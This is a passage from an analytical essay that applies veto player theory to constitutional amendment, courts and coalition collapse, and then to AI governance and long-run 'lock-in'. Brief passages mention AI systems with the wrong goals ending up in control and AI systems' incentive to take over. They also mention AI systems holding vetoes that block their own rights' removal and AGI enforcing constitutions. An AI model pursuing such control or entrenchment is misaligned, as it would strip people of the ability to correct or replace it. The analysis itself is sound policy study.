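In Germany, both chambers must approve an amendment by two-thirds. If the parties had the same shares of the seats in both, Tsebelis would count the chambers as one. He therefore measures how much their composition differs. If x₁ is the first party's share of seats in one chamber and y₁ its share in the other, and so on for all n parties, the difference is

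D = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

For Germany at the end of 2013, D was 0.281, which gives a score of ⅔ × 1.281 = 0.854. Tsebelis adds 0.01 because the rule requires two-thirds of all members, not just of those present, so the final score is 0.864.

Greece scores 1.10. Two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, one by three-fifths and the other by a simple majority, with an election in between. The ranking fits the two countries' histories, since Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times since 1949, while Greece had revised its 1975 constitution only four times by 2019.

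The index is cruder than the theory behind it. It adds 0.01 each for a quorum requirement and a compulsory second vote, although one may be a much greater obstacle than the other. It subtracts only 0.01 for an alternative procedure, which in theory could make a constitution far easier to amend, because a provision is secure only if no available procedure can change it.

Chile's constitution offered three amendment procedures. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) calculates that every provision could be changed by at least one of them, which leaves the constitution's core, the set of provisions that cannot be changed, empty. Yet his index of constitutional rigidity gives Chile a score of 1.19, far above the average of 0.89. The high score may describe Chilean politics better than the empty core does, because the third procedure lets a president call a plebiscite against the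 wishes of Congress, and no elected president has risked doing so.

### Why easy rules do not guarantee amendments

The theory predicts that rigid rules lower the average rate of constitutional amendment and make countries' rates more alike. As with ordinary laws, easy rules permit change but do not cause it, so rates under easy rules can vary widely with how often politicians want change. Suppose politicians in one country want an amendment in 60 per cent of years and politicians in another want one in 10 per cent. If nine attempts in ten succeed under easy rules, the countries will amend their constitutions in 54 and 9 per cent of years. If only one attempt in ten succeeds under rigid rules, the figures will be 6 and 1 per cent. The average falls from 31.5 to 3.5 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to 5.

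In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared 790 past and present constitutions and found that the effects of amendment rules were "never statistically significant" and often went in the opposite direction from the one expected. They attributed amendment rates mainly to culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amendments are desirable. They measured culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which predicted later amendments better than the rules did.

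Tsebelis objects that many of the 790 constitutions belonged to dictatorships, which may ignore their own amendment rules. He also objects to Ginsburg and Melton's measure of culture, which is how often a country amended its previous constitution. Most of the democracies he examined kept equally strict amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so a country may amend its new constitution as often as its old one because the rules are the same. The past amendment rate would then reflect rules as well as attitudes. This is a good reason to distrust the measure, but it does not show that attitudes are unimportant.

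In his 2021 study of 94 democracies, Tsebelis found that countries one standard deviation higher on his index of constitutional rigidity amended their constitutions less often, by about a third of a standard deviation. This is clear evidence that the rules matter in democracies. It also means that the index accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in amendment rates, so culture, party politics and chance may explain much of the rest.

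The 2025 book extends the test to 103 democracies and separates amendments by importance, using ratings from experts on each country. "Fundamental" amendments transformed at least one area of a constitution, while "significant" ones changed an important part of it. Tsebelis (2025) reports the estimates in *Appendix 6.A.1*, and the table converts them into the effect of a one-standard-deviation (0.29-point) increase in rigidity.

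| Amendments counted | Average share of years with an amendment | Change in that share | Change in variance between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | −8.6 points | −23% (not statistically significant) |
| Significant and fundamental | 12% | −4.4 points | −44% |
| Fundamental only | 4% | −1.7 points | −80% |

The predicted fall in variance is clear for the more important amendments but uncertain when all amendments are taken together. Tsebelis concludes that the rules matter more when more is at stake.

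The effect on the average does not support that conclusion. In all three rows, the rate falls by a little over a third. The evidence for this fall is weakest for fundamental amendments. *Appendix 6.A.2* repeats the tests with stricter definitions of democracy, and in the four strictest samples rigidity has no statistically significant effect on the average rate of fundamental amendments.

Tsebelis's conclusion therefore depends on the variance, which has a simpler explanation. An amendment rate cannot fall below zero, so countries that almost never make fundamental amendments cannot differ much in their rates. Anything that made such amendments rare would reduce the variance in the same way. The result is what the theory predicts, but it adds little to the evidence that rigid rules make amendments rarer.

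### What culture explains

Better measures of culture give some support to Ginsburg and Melton's idea that culture affects how often constitutions are amended. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* uses survey-based scores for national attitudes in 54 countries. More individualistic countries, and those more comfortable with uncertainty, amend their constitutions more often. After accounting for these attitudes, the study finds no robust link between a country's amendment rate and the rate under its previous constitution, which casts doubt on Ginsburg and Melton's use of that earlier rate to measure culture.

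Tsebelis (2025), in *Appendix 6.A.3*, compares constitutional rigidity with political trust, group membership and civic activism as predictors of amendments in 57 countries. When all four are in the same model, more rigid rules are associated with fewer amendments of every kind. Civic activism is associated with more amendments overall, but not with more significant or fundamental ones. Culture may therefore affect how readily a country makes minor amendments, while the rules affect major ones too. However, with only 57 countries and few major amendments, the test could easily have missed a cultural effect on major amendments.

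Attitudes also influence whether politicians follow constitutional rules. In 1962 Charles de Gaulle asked French voters to approve direct elections for the presidency, bypassing the parliamentary vote that an amendment required. Most constitutional scholars called this illegal, but the critics accepted the result after voters approved the change. An index based on written rules cannot account for such a case, even in a democracy.

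### Courts and agencies inside the core

If the veto players cannot agree on a new law, whoever interprets the old one gains power. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president stand at 4, 6 and 7 on a policy scale, and an existing law is ambiguous. Judges can interpret it as any policy from 4 to 7, the range called the core, and the three will not agree on a new law to reverse them.

Judges who would prefer 2 do better by choosing 4, the nearest point in the core. If they choose 2, all three veto players will want a higher number and can agree on anything up to 6.

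Judges have more freedom if they base a decision on the constitution, because their opponents then need an amendment to reverse it. If the constitutional core runs from 2 to 9, the judges can choose 2 after all. They can also change their minds later, as the US Supreme Court did when it recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022 without any relevant change in the constitution's text. Veto players who keep a law from changing may therefore leave its meaning to a court that can change it at will.

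An election can end this protection. After the Supreme Court ruled against Ledbetter in 2007, a Senate filibuster blocked the first attempt to reverse it. The Democrats gained seats and the presidency in the 2008 elections, and the reversal was the first bill Barack Obama signed as president.

Opponents of the desegregation ruling had no such opportunity. Southern senators had used the filibuster to block civil rights bills, so Congress had not ended segregation. But because the Court had relied on the constitution, reversing the ruling required the support of two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states. About a hundred members of Congress, less than a fifth of the total, signed a declaration against the ruling in 1956.

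A ruling that nobody can reverse may still have little effect. Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* reports that in the 1963–64 school year barely 1 per cent of Black children in the eleven states of the former Confederacy attended school with white children. Desegregation accelerated after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allowed the government to withhold money from segregated schools. The Supreme Court could set the law without Congress, but it needed the other branches to enforce it.

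Deadlock gives agencies freedom for the same reason it gives courts freedom. As long as an agency's decisions stay within the core, the legislature cannot agree to overrule them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in federally funded programmes but did not say how quickly schools had to desegregate, so the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare wrote its own standards and tightened them in 1966. An agency is less secure than a court, however, because a president can usually dismiss its head and judges can reject its decisions. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws, which shifted some of this freedom from agencies to courts.

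### Do rigid constitutions make courts bolder?

Robert Cooter and Tom Ginsburg made an early test of this idea in 1996 by looking at how countries had made producers liable for injuries from their products even without negligence. As they expected, courts were more likely to have developed this rule without the legislature where a law had to overcome more vetoes. Michele Santoni and Francesco Zucchini studied Italy's constitutional court from 1956 to 1992 and found that it challenged laws more often when the parties needed for a constitutional amendment were further apart. Their study is useful because it compares the same court at different times, but it covers only one country.

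*Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence*, another chapter of Tsebelis's 2025 book, compares thirty democracies, using court cases from 2003. It measures independence by how often the highest constitutional court struck down the sitting government's measures when ruling on their constitutionality. An increase in rigidity of 0.29 points went with an increase of about 13 percentage points in the share of measures struck down (p = 0.038). Tsebelis also expected this share to vary more among courts under rigid constitutions, since judges who are free to oppose a government may happen to agree with it, but that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.268).

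The main result depends heavily on countries with very few cases. Canada's court made a single relevant ruling, against the government, and so scored 100 per cent. The United States had three rulings and Israel one. Each counts as much as Belgium, which had 422 rulings.

Across all thirty countries, courts struck down an average of 56 per cent of measures where constitutional rigidity was above 1 and 36 per cent where it was lower. Among the fourteen countries with at least twenty rulings, the averages were 39 and 33 per cent. Excluding Argentina, where the court struck down 22 of 23 measures, lowers the more rigid group's average to 30 per cent, below that of the other group. These data are too limited to confirm or refute the theory.

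The measure is also hard to interpret because a government may avoid passing laws it knows the court will reject. A powerful court may therefore strike down very few laws, just as a president with a strong veto may rarely use it.

### When governments and regimes fall

Deadlock may also bring down a government or a regime. Tsebelis expects deadlocked coalitions to resign, which lets parties with closer aims form a new government. In a presidential system, the president and the legislature usually serve fixed terms, so neither can easily remove the other. He expects deadlock there to threaten the regime instead, because a president, a legislature or an army may act outside the constitution.

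The political scientist Paul Warwick found fairly good evidence that coalition governments tend to fall sooner when their parties are further apart ideologically. This fits veto player theory's prediction but does not show that blocked laws bring governments down, since parties with little in common may quarrel over many things. Some diverse coalitions, such as Finland's, have also lasted a long time.

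The claim about presidential regimes has less support. Presidential democracies have broken down more often than parliamentary ones, but when José Antonio Cheibub compared post-war democracies, he found little sign that deadlock was the cause. He argued that the difference arose mainly because presidential democracies more often followed military dictatorships, and democracies with such a past are fragile under any system.

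Two crises in Chile fit the prediction. In 1924 the military intervened after a long struggle between President Arturo Alessandri and Congress. Alessandri then had a small committee draft a new constitution, which he put to a plebiscite in 1925. In 1973 the armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, whose opponents had a majority in Congress but lacked the two-thirds of the Senate they needed to remove him. Deadlock probably contributed to both coups, but Chile was also in a severe economic crisis in 1973, and many countries have gone through similar deadlocks without a coup.

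### Replacing a constitution

The American political scientist John Burgess argued in 1890 that a constitution's amendment rules help determine whether a state develops peacefully or suffers stagnation and revolution. If people cannot amend a constitution, they have more reason to replace it. Tsebelis offers tentative support. Of the nine democratic constitutions in his data that were more than a century old, he classed six as flexible and only three, those of the United States, Canada and Austria, as rigid. The score of 0.667 that he gives Austria in his 2025 book would move it to the flexible group, making the split seven to two. But these are only the constitutions that survived, and he notes that a proper test would have to include those that did not.

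Chile adopted its present constitution in 1980, under the dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet. Elected governments later amended it many times, but an attempt at further revision failed in 2017. Mass protests broke out in October 2019, and within a month most parties had agreed to let voters decide whether to replace it. Couso (2024) describes this agreement as a way to channel the uprising through institutions. In 2020, 78 per cent voted for a new constitution.

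Tsebelis places Chile's process at his third level because the constitution did not provide for an elected convention to write its successor. But the second and third levels overlap here, because Congress first amended the constitution, a second-level change, to add the new procedure.

In the final step, a referendum, Chileans rejected one draft in 2022, with 62 per cent against, and another in 2023, with 56 per cent against. Holding a referendum should have made change easier. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* argues that simple majority rule usually leaves no core to protect the existing constitution, so someone who knows what the voters want can nearly always find a proposal they will accept.

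Voters can want change and still reject both proposals. For example, if the median voter is at 0 and the existing constitution is at 1, she accepts anything between −1 and 1 but rejects a left-wing draft at −3 and a right-wing draft at 3.

Something like this may have happened in Chile. In the first convention, a draft article needed two-thirds of the votes, but the right held only 37 of the 155 seats, too few to block anything alone. In the second, right-wing parties had enough seats to reach the required three-fifths without the left. So one side could write each draft without the other's consent. If both sides had held a veto, agreeing on a text would have been harder, but voters might have been more likely to accept it.

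Other explanations are possible. Voting was voluntary in 2020 and compulsory in 2022, so many who rejected the first draft had not voted in 2020. Some probably also used the referendum to express dissatisfaction with the government. Couso questions more broadly whether an elected assembly and a ratifying referendum are a good way to make a constitution at all.

The attempt to replace the constitution made the existing one easier to amend. In August 2022, two weeks before the first draft failed, Congress lowered the majority required for amendments to four-sevenths in each chamber. Some chapters had previously required three-fifths and others two-thirds.

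## What vetoes would preserve when transformative AI arrives

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It could arrive when most large decisions need the consent of many actors, such as rival states, the branches of each government, and the companies that own the models and the chips. Veto player theory implies that many of the rules in force at that time would survive, whether or not they suited the new conditions. What survives in each field depends on what happens by default when the actors there fail to agree.

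Tsebelis developed his theory for legislation and constitutions, so applying it to AI is an inference. Some writers on the long-run effects of AI want power spread more widely for their own reasons. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that several branches of government oversee military AI and that more than one supplier provide it. It also favours a multilateral project to build the most powerful systems. These measures are mainly meant to reduce the risk that a leader, a company or a single country seizes control.

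An actor with influence over AI has a veto only over decisions that cannot go ahead without that actor. A company that declines to build a powerful model cannot stop competitors from building one. The countries that supply chip makers are in a stronger position. Forethought notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain, and that new factories and lithography machines take a long time to build. It expects these countries to have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In Tsebelis's terms, a sole supplier has a veto over new chip factories until somebody finds a substitute, but not over how customers use the chips they already own.

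### Vetoes over rules and vetoes over actions

A veto over common rules lets its holder block a law or treaty that would bind everyone, while a veto over actions lets its holder stop someone from doing a particular thing, such as training a model or launching a spacecraft.

Suppose ten governments can each veto proposals about AI, and each approves a given proposal with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others. All ten approve about 11 per cent of the time. If the proposal is a treaty to restrict AI development, it fails 89 per cent of the time, and companies carry on building. If the ten governments must instead license every large training run, 89 per cent of the runs never start. With the same number of vetoes and the same chance of agreement, vetoes over the treaty preserve the existing law while the technology changes, whereas vetoes over training runs hold back the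 technology.

Creating a veto over actions usually requires a law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators, first reported by Reuters, that would give the US government that power. Before any official can use it, the House, the Senate and the president have to agree to the draft, or Congress has to override the president. The existing vetoes over rules therefore make a licensing system hard to create and, once it is in force, hard to repeal.

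The effect of a shutdown power also depends on how many officials must agree to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would also authorise the secretaries of homeland security and commerce and the director of national intelligence to step in if a system is causing harm. If a law let any one of three officials order a shutdown, each would have a veto over running the model. If it required all three to sign the order, any of them could block the shutdown, and the model would keep running until they agreed.

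Vetoes over actions also work only against people they can reach. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposes a moratorium on AI development because he thinks the United States would lose its edge to China. An American licensing office cannot block a foreign developer who doesn't need its licence. To stop training runs abroad, a government needs either an agreement with other states or control over something developers there have to buy.

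### The same players with different defaults

On a scale of strictness, 0 means no rule about advanced AI and 10 means a full ban on building and deploying it. Three hypothetical veto players have ideal points at 2, 5 and 8. The table shows which policies each would accept in place of three starting points. A player may be indifferent between the starting point and a policy at either end of a range.

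| Rule in force | Player at 2 accepts | Player at 5 accepts | Player at 8 accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 10 | No change |
| 10 (full ban) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |

If there is no rule, the players can agree on a strictness of 4 at most, because the player at 2 would rather have no rule than anything stricter. If there is a full ban, they can't agree on anything below 6, because the player at 8 would rather keep the ban. A rule at 3 stays where it is.

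Who writes the proposal also matters, but less than the starting point. Starting from no rule, the player at 2 would propose 2 and either of the others would propose 4. Starting from a ban, the player at 8 would propose 8 and either of the others would propose 6. The player at 8 therefore does better when an opponent writes the proposal under an initial ban, which gives 6, than when she writes it herself under no rule, which gives 4. All these outcomes lie between 2 and 8, where the three players can no longer agree on any change, so the first agreement stays in place unless their aims or the circumstances change.

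The example has only one issue, strictness. Real negotiators could trade strictness for something else, such as access to chips or a share of the profits, and this might break a deadlock that looks complete in the example.

### A European law with a start date

For part of the European Union's AI Act, doing nothing would have made the rules stricter. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages, according to the Council of the EU. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026, so anyone who opposed them had to get the law changed before then.

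The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. In November 2025, after complaints about this and about compliance costs, the European Commission proposed delaying key duties under the EU AI Act, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates.

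They reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, but it changed nothing until the formal steps were complete. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the Parliament's approval to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) reports that the lawmakers prioritised this part of the package because of the August date. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls "the very last minute". It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started.

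Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation, since it postpones only parts of the timetable.

Parliament and the Council could each veto the delay, and a veto by either would have let the duties begin on schedule. In theory this favours whoever wants strict rules. Both institutions nevertheless agreed to the delay, but that need not mean they wanted lax rules. Suppose the rules now in effect have a strictness of 3, the scheduled rules have a strictness of 10 because companies would have to comply without standards, and the two institutions want 4 and 6. Both want stricter rules than the current ones, but 3 is closer than 10 to what each wants, so both prefer the delay to the scheduled rules. Both would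 like 4 even more, but with the deadline approaching they may only have time to agree on a delay. An institution that wanted 8 would refuse the delay and let the duties start.

Only the votes are known, and these numbers are invented, but they still show that a scheduled start date protects a rule only if at least one veto player prefers the rule, as it will work on that date, to a postponement. The new dates work the same way as the old one. The duties for stand-alone systems will begin in December 2027 unless the two institutions agree on a further change.

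### No general rule from the US Congress

In the United States, inaction leaves companies largely free to decide how to develop advanced AI. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. In September 2026 Roll Call found no bill with a critical mass of support, although several had sponsors from both parties. President Donald Trump had called the danger a "hoax", and Johnson had said that the companies could regulate themselves.

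Later that month the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can stop. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board that could set binding standards, and it would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the Republican Ted Cruz objected. The Senate also blocked a bill by the Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency shutdown mechanism.

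Cruz's objection is weak evidence of how a normal vote would have gone, because unanimous consent makes each of the hundred senators a veto player. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he was working on another bill, about catastrophic risks, with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Several actors may therefore prefer some federal law to none and still fail to pass one, because each is holding out for a different version.

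On the day of Cruz's objection, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary commitment instead. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and left open whether its steps would later become law. Vetoes do not protect this kind of promise. A company may hurt its reputation by abandoning the commitment, but it does not need the consent of several institutions, as it would to change a law.

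The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and their leaders now want to act on AI. In a public letter, Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper complains that the Senate is moving too slowly and suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, promises mandatory independent evaluations and developer liability, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

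The election moved the House and the Senate closer together but did not remove any veto player. With 56 senators, the Democrats would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. They would need eleven to override a veto in a full Senate, as well as two-thirds of the House. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, although Giella thinks he might reconsider on AI because it is one of the few issues with support in both parties. If his ideal point on the strictness scale were 1, he would sign a law of up to 2, and a stricter law would need enough Republican votes to override his veto.

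When Congress doesn't act, the states can still pass their own rules. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reported that they were increasingly doing so, six months after Trump had warned them against it. State laws raise the default that federal lawmakers face. In the strictness example, three federal players who start from 0 can agree on as much as 4. If state laws first bring the country to 3, the same players can no longer agree on any change, so the state laws rule out the stricter federal law that was possible before.

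State laws can also make a federal deal more attractive. Companies may prefer one moderately strict federal law to many different state laws, so they might accept federal rules in exchange for overriding state ones. A House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would make this kind of trade. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

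Like other expiry dates, the three-year limit changes whose veto matters. Deadlock favours supporters of the override until the override expires, and supporters of state regulation after that. If the override were permanent, deadlock would always favour its supporters.

### Weapons and outer space

Arms control treaties have very different defaults. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no end date. It covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already bans biological weapons designed with the help of AI, and states don't need to agree on an amendment. But the convention has no inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added one, and the negotiations collapsed. If nothing changes, states will keep a broad ban with no reliable way to verify compliance.

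The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also continues indefinitely, because its members removed the original time limit in 1995. Each of the five nuclear powers it recognises can block an amendment, so deadlock preserves the distinction between these five and everyone else. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had an end date. Its text allowed one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026. Unless they agree on a successor, no treaty limits these weapons.

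Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons proceed by consensus, so any participating state can block new rules. Without new rules, the general law of armed conflict still applies. It restricts how an army may use a weapon, for example by forbidding attacks on civilians, but does not require a human to approve each attack.

Treaties also let members withdraw, which domestic laws do not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year's. Other members' vetoes can stop a state from changing the rules for everyone, but not from leaving.

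The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids states to claim territory in space. It is less clear about companies that extract resources. Forethought considers it unresolved which private uses would violate the treaty, and describes American policy as very permissive. The treaty makes each government responsible for authorising and supervising its own companies, which gives the home government, but no other, a veto over their launches. Unless states agree on further rules, a company with one willing government can start extracting resources, and states that object can only protest or put pressure on that government.

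Forethought suggests that new laws or treaties could require international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system, or multilateral approval before anyone uses certain resources within it. At present, a state that wants to expand into space can block a restrictive treaty and go ahead. The proposal would let a state that opposes the expansion block it, so the veto would apply to actions rather than rules.

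### Chips, land and the legal standing of AI systems

Property law assigns computing power and land to particular owners and lets them decide on most uses. Without agreement on a change, the owners keep these assets and the income from them. This default would matter more if AI did most of the work that people now do for wages, because more of the world's income would then go to the owners of chips, energy and land. The distribution of income could therefore change greatly even if property law stayed the same.

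Governments limit what owners can do. In many places a data centre needs planning permission, so the local authority can veto building on that site, but the company can apply elsewhere. Governments can also buy land without the owner's consent. The United States requires a licence to export controlled advanced chips to China, so the default is no sale. But officials can loosen or tighten these controls without a new law, so the controls are less stable than a rule that only Congress can change.

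AI systems cannot own property or bring a lawsuit, and the companies that own them can copy, alter or delete them. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, which leaves the question to their legislatures rather than their courts. Without agreement on a change, AI systems will remain property, even if people come to believe that some of them can suffer.

Forethought raises the possibility of giving AI systems welfare rights and a right to own themselves, which would oblige people to pay them for their work. It argues that this could be right if AI systems have moral status, might reduce their incentive to take over, and could slow an intelligence explosion. It also argues that people do not yet know enough to settle the question and that any decision should be temporary.

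Veto player theory gives a further reason for caution about granting AI systems votes or a guaranteed share of seats. AI systems with these rights might be able to block any law that removed those rights. Their developers could also gain influence through the systems they had trained. An expiry date would help only if the law allowed the rights to lapse without the AI systems' consent. By contrast, a law against mistreating AI systems creates no new veto player, so the legislature that passed it can repeal it.

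### Why the timing matters

Vetoes preserve whatever exists when they become enforceable, so a delay of a few years can greatly change what they preserve. Suppose countries A and B each have 10 units of computing power. A's stock doubles every year and B's grows by half. They are considering a treaty that would bar either from adding computing power without the other's consent. If it takes effect at once, each keeps half of the total. If the same treaty takes effect after one year, A keeps 57 per cent, and after three years, 70 per cent.

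Both countries must first agree to the treaty, and A has a reason to wait. A might still accept an early freeze if it fears that B will overtake it or that the race will end in disaster. Forethought argues that the United States would do better with 80 per cent of a very large gain than with an 80 per cent chance of all of it. The argument is reasonable, since the last fifth of such a gain is worth less than each earlier fifth, but it depends on each side trusting the other to share. Announcing a freeze can also backfire if everyone builds as much as possible before it starts.

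Agreements may be easier to reach before anyone knows who will gain from blocking them. Forethought thinks that an advocate could get a clause about resources beyond the solar system into a new space law without much opposition. But governments expect rapid expansion into space to be at least decades away, so they do not take the subject seriously. An agreement could get around this by taking effect only after a specified event, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Once the event happened, the new rule would apply without further action, as with the start date in the AI Act. The parties would have to define the event clearly, since anyone who could dispute whether it had happened would have something close to a veto over the start.

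Technology can change what a rule does after it takes effect, which is a form of policy drift. Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less, the law will cover fewer and fewer of them. In the example with players at 2, 5 and 8, suppose the law starts at an effective strictness of 5 and loses one point a year. The players cannot agree on any correction for the first three years, while the strictness falls to 2, so the player at 2 gets a much looser rule without having to pass anything. A year later the strictness is 1, and the players can agree to raise it to 3 at most. Even if they wait until it reaches 0, they can only raise it to 4.

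A law with a fixed threshold can also become stricter than intended if computing becomes so cheap that ordinary models exceed the threshold. Once the law's effective strictness passes 8, all three players want to relax it.

Rules about the release of models can drift in a different way. Warner's bill would have given the safety board 45 days with a model before release. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) notes that frontier models already write their own internal code. If companies shifted their most important work to models they never released, a rule tied to release would cover less and less of that work unless it also applied to internal use.

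Lawmakers can limit drift by banning a result instead of a method, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, or by giving officials discretion. An agency that can block "unsafe" models can use that power against techniques that did not exist when the law passed. But a later government can also use the power less, or for other purposes, without asking the legislature.

The effect of a date in a law can also drift. A review after twenty years may be frequent enough at the present speed of change, but if events moved ten times as fast, it would come after two centuries' worth of change at today's rate. Forethought therefore suggests that some laws could expire after the world has carried out a certain amount of computation, rather than on a fixed date. Such a deadline would keep pace with AI, but human legislators would have much less time to agree on a renewal.

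## How long a frozen status quo could last and whether it would be good

A veto preserves a rule only while its holder is able and willing to use it. This has rarely lasted very long, because leaders die, their successors want different things, and rival states invade. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change.

The most detailed version of the argument is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They conclude that people could then build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to build them.

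One definition of lock-in is based on how predictable the future is. A feature of society is locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows. The more common definition, a state that nobody can leave, would exclude cases where rulers could change course but never will. Lock-in also differs from policy stability. Policy stability is almost zero under a dictator who needs nobody's consent, yet his policies could last as long as he does if he never changes his mind.

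### Institutions that AI enforces

MacAskill describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution, give the AGI the goal of enforcing it, and build all military and police systems to obey the constitution and refer disputes to that AGI. Copies stored in many places would protect the AGI against accidents. If later systems seemed to be drifting, the government could start the original version and ask how it interprets the text, which MacAskill compares to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

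Digital error correction can keep an AGI's files intact for millions of years, but keeping its goals constant while it learns about a changing world is harder. As one remedy, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having many copies with slightly different experiences judge a question independently, then following the majority. If each of eleven copies had a 10 per cent chance of misreading a clause, the majority would misread it only about 0.03 per cent of the time. This works against random errors, but not if the same new argument misleads every copy. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out all sources of drift, but add that an institution that feared drift enough could stop philosophical or even technological progress to prevent it.

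The plan also requires developers to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If developers never learn how, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in control, and human vetoes would then have no effect.

Their argument applies to an institution that already dominates the world, or that most of the world's powers have agreed to create. Where many actors have vetoes, nobody dominates at the start, so most of the powers would have to agree to create the institution. MacAskill thinks two countries could adopt an AI-enforced treaty if each could verify that all the other's military and police systems followed it. Such a treaty might appeal even to countries that agree on little else, because each would secure its own veto.

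### Which vetoes would survive

MacAskill lists several other developments that could make the future more predictable. The table applies veto player theory to them.

| Development | What stays constant | Effect on vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution or treaty | The rules in the text | Preserves vetoes if the text grants them |
| Very long lives | The people in power | Keeps the same veto holders, if they keep their positions |
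| Designed successors and self-modification | Values | Keeps ideal points where they are |
| Technological maturity | Available technology | Ends a major source of policy drift |
| Defence much easier than attack | Control of territory | Gives each owner a veto over its own territory |
| Global dictatorship | The ruler | Removes everyone else's veto |

Of the mechanisms considered here, only AI enforcement can directly preserve a right to veto common rules, and its effect depends on what the AI enforces. Suppose a treaty gives ten governments a veto over amendments. If the AI enforces this procedure, the ten can still change anything they all want to. If it enforces the treaty's present content, the AI is in effect an eleventh veto player whose ideal point is the status quo. The winset is then empty, and the treaty stays in force even if all ten governments come to oppose it.

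At present, a status quo in the core can become changeable when a veto player dies or loses an election and the successor has different aims. That could stop happening if people lived indefinitely, chose their successors' values, or altered their own minds so that they could never give up a belief. Technological maturity, the point at which people have discovered nearly every possible technology, would end most of the drift that new inventions cause. A status quo in the core could then stay there without anyone having planned it.

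Longer lives alone may not extend rulers' time in power by much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons.

Defence could matter most in space, where MacAskill thinks star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever claimed one first could keep it indefinitely. Each owner would then have a veto over what happened in its own system, but not over what its neighbours did.

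### From ten years to forever

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

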